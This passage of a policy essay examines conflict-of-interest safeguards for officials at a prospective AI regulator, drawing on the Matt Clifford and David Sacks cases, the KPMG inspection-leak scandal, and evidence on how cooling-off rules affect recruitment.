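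The August safeguards might have worked, but the public couldn't judge them because the government hadn't published them. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked for the assessment, the advice and the details of the safeguards. McDonald's letter listed the later safeguards in full but only summarised the earlier ones. It also didn't answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. Arguably, it isn't enough when the official leads the public body while still working for the company. ARIA doesn't license anyone, so the case for this view would be much stronger at a regulator.

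### David Sacks

Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 as an unpaid special government employee. He kept many of his investments and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he had co-founded. In a letter to the federal ethics office, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that the role had shrunk before he started because he didn't want to give up Craft.

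Warren's letter says that Sacks and Craft disposed of more than $200 million in cryptocurrency assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

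White House waivers allowed this, one covering cryptocurrency and the other AI. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates both to March 2025, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates the AI waiver to June. The cryptocurrency waiver said that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but that they were too small a part of his wealth to matter, since his remaining stakes in private cryptocurrency companies came to less than 3.8 per cent of his investment assets.

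Sacks is a billionaire, but his total investment assets are not public. If they came to $1 billion, 3.8 per cent of them would be $38 million. The ordinary exemption lets an official working on a company's case hold up to $15,000 of its shares. Perhaps $38 million wouldn't sway a billionaire, but the public would have to take that on trust.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks replied on his podcast that selling his holdings had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, as quoted in Warren's letter, the White House consulted the office but made the decision itself. Trump had recently fired the office's director.

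The length of Sacks's service caused a separate dispute. Part-time advisers get looser rules because their work is supposed to be temporary. Craft had said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the 130-day limit. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter from eight members of Congress, who noted that it was the administration's 167th business day and asked how many days he had worked. He left the role in March 2026, telling Bloomberg that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported.

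Sacks had far larger financial interests than anyone has attributed to Burns, yet he served for 14 months and Burns for about four days. The White House could waive the conflict rules for Sacks, whom it wanted as an adviser, and it didn't need those rules to remove Burns as director. Conflict rules give a regulator little protection if the politician who appoints its officials can waive them alone. For an AI agency, Congress could require the ethics office to agree to each waiver and publish it before the official starts work.

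### How KPMG got the inspection plans

An official can also do harm by taking secrets to a new employer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audits of companies listed in the United States, and it keeps secret which audits it will inspect until shortly before each inspection. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in these inspections when it hired Brian Sweet from the board in 2015.

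Sweet brought confidential documents to KPMG, and his new colleagues soon wanted to know which of the firm's audits the board would inspect. Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the board, sent him more information and then joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, another board employee, leaked inspection plans in 2016 and 2017 while he was looking for a job at the firm. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review the chosen audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner reported receiving advance notice of an inspection.

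KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 in a settlement that also covered cheating on its internal training exams. Prosecutors brought criminal fraud charges against Sweet, Holder, Wada and three KPMG executives. But in 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case that a government agency's confidential regulatory plans are not property under the fraud laws, which makes such prosecutions harder. A law creating an AI regulator should therefore make leaking unpublished tests a specific crime.

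A one-year ban on joining an inspected firm would have made Sweet's documents much less useful, because the 2015 list would have been out of date. It wouldn't have stopped Wada, who leaked while still working for the regulator, but limiting who could see the full list might have. An AI regulator could give each tester only the tests they need, and replace some tests whenever someone leaves for a developer.

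### What strict rules do to recruitment

No study has measured how cooling-off periods affect the recruitment of AI specialists. The closest evidence comes from *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, which used federal pay records. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies only to officials whose basic pay is above a certain level, and the paper found an unusual number of people paid just below it. At agencies with wide regulatory powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, about a third of regulators seemed to be holding their pay down to avoid the ban, giving up around 5 per cent of what they could have earned.

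That is a strong reaction to a mild rule, since the ban doesn't stop anyone from taking a job. A ban on joining developers would presumably deter more people. But the study covers people who were already in government, so it can't show how many others decided not to apply because of the rule. The officials who care most about a later industry job may also be the ones whose departure would hurt a regulator least, unless they are its best engineers.

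In 2005 the National Institutes of Health, the main American agency for medical research, banned its scientists from consulting for drug companies and restricted their shareholdings. In a survey the following year, nearly 40 per cent of its hands-on researchers said they were looking for other jobs, or thinking about it, because of the new rules. More people say this than leave, so the figure probably overstates how many left.

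Sacks reportedly accepted a smaller role to keep his firm, so he might not have joined the government without waivers and part-time status. Burns, by contrast, reportedly gave up his stock. A regulator that insists on divestment will lose some candidates like Sacks but can still hire people like Burns, provided it then lets them do the job.

The cost of a ban on later jobs depends mostly on how many employers it covers. Suppose a specialist leaving the regulator could earn $500,000 a year at a developer or $350,000 at an independent evaluator. A two-year ban on working for any developer would cost them $300,000, more than a year's federal pay. A one-year ban on joining only the companies whose cases they had decided would often cost them nothing, because other developers could hire them. It would still remove much of the temptation to please a particular company.

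A regulator could also pay departing staff while its rules bar them from taking a job, as the European Central Bank does for some of its staff. If 50 specialists left each year, paying each of them for six months at the General Schedule maximum would cost about $4.9 million, nearly half of CAISSI's annual budget. If the ban applied only to staff who had decided licensing cases, and ten of the 50 had done so, the cost would be less than $1 million.

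Loose rules also do harm, although nobody can measure how much. If a regulator clears a model and the official responsible turns out to own shares in the developer, the public may doubt every other clearance, including the sound ones. A rival that has lost its licence would cite those shares in court.

Strict rules therefore seem most worthwhile for shareholdings and confidential information. Divestment costs a full-time recruit relatively little once the tax relief applies, though they give up any later rise in the shares. A duty to keep tests confidential places almost no burden on an honest person. A regulator can be more relaxed about past employers, since a specialist recused from one company's cases for a year still has plenty of other work. Bans on later jobs hurt recruitment most, so they should be short and apply mainly to the people who make licensing decisions, who have more reason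 than testers to please a future employer.

An agency can also reduce the burden of these rules without loosening them. It could tell candidates in writing, before they quit their current jobs, which shares they must sell and which cases they won't be allowed to work on. It should also settle any political objections by then, so that no other recruit gives up stock and moves across the country for a job that lasts four days.
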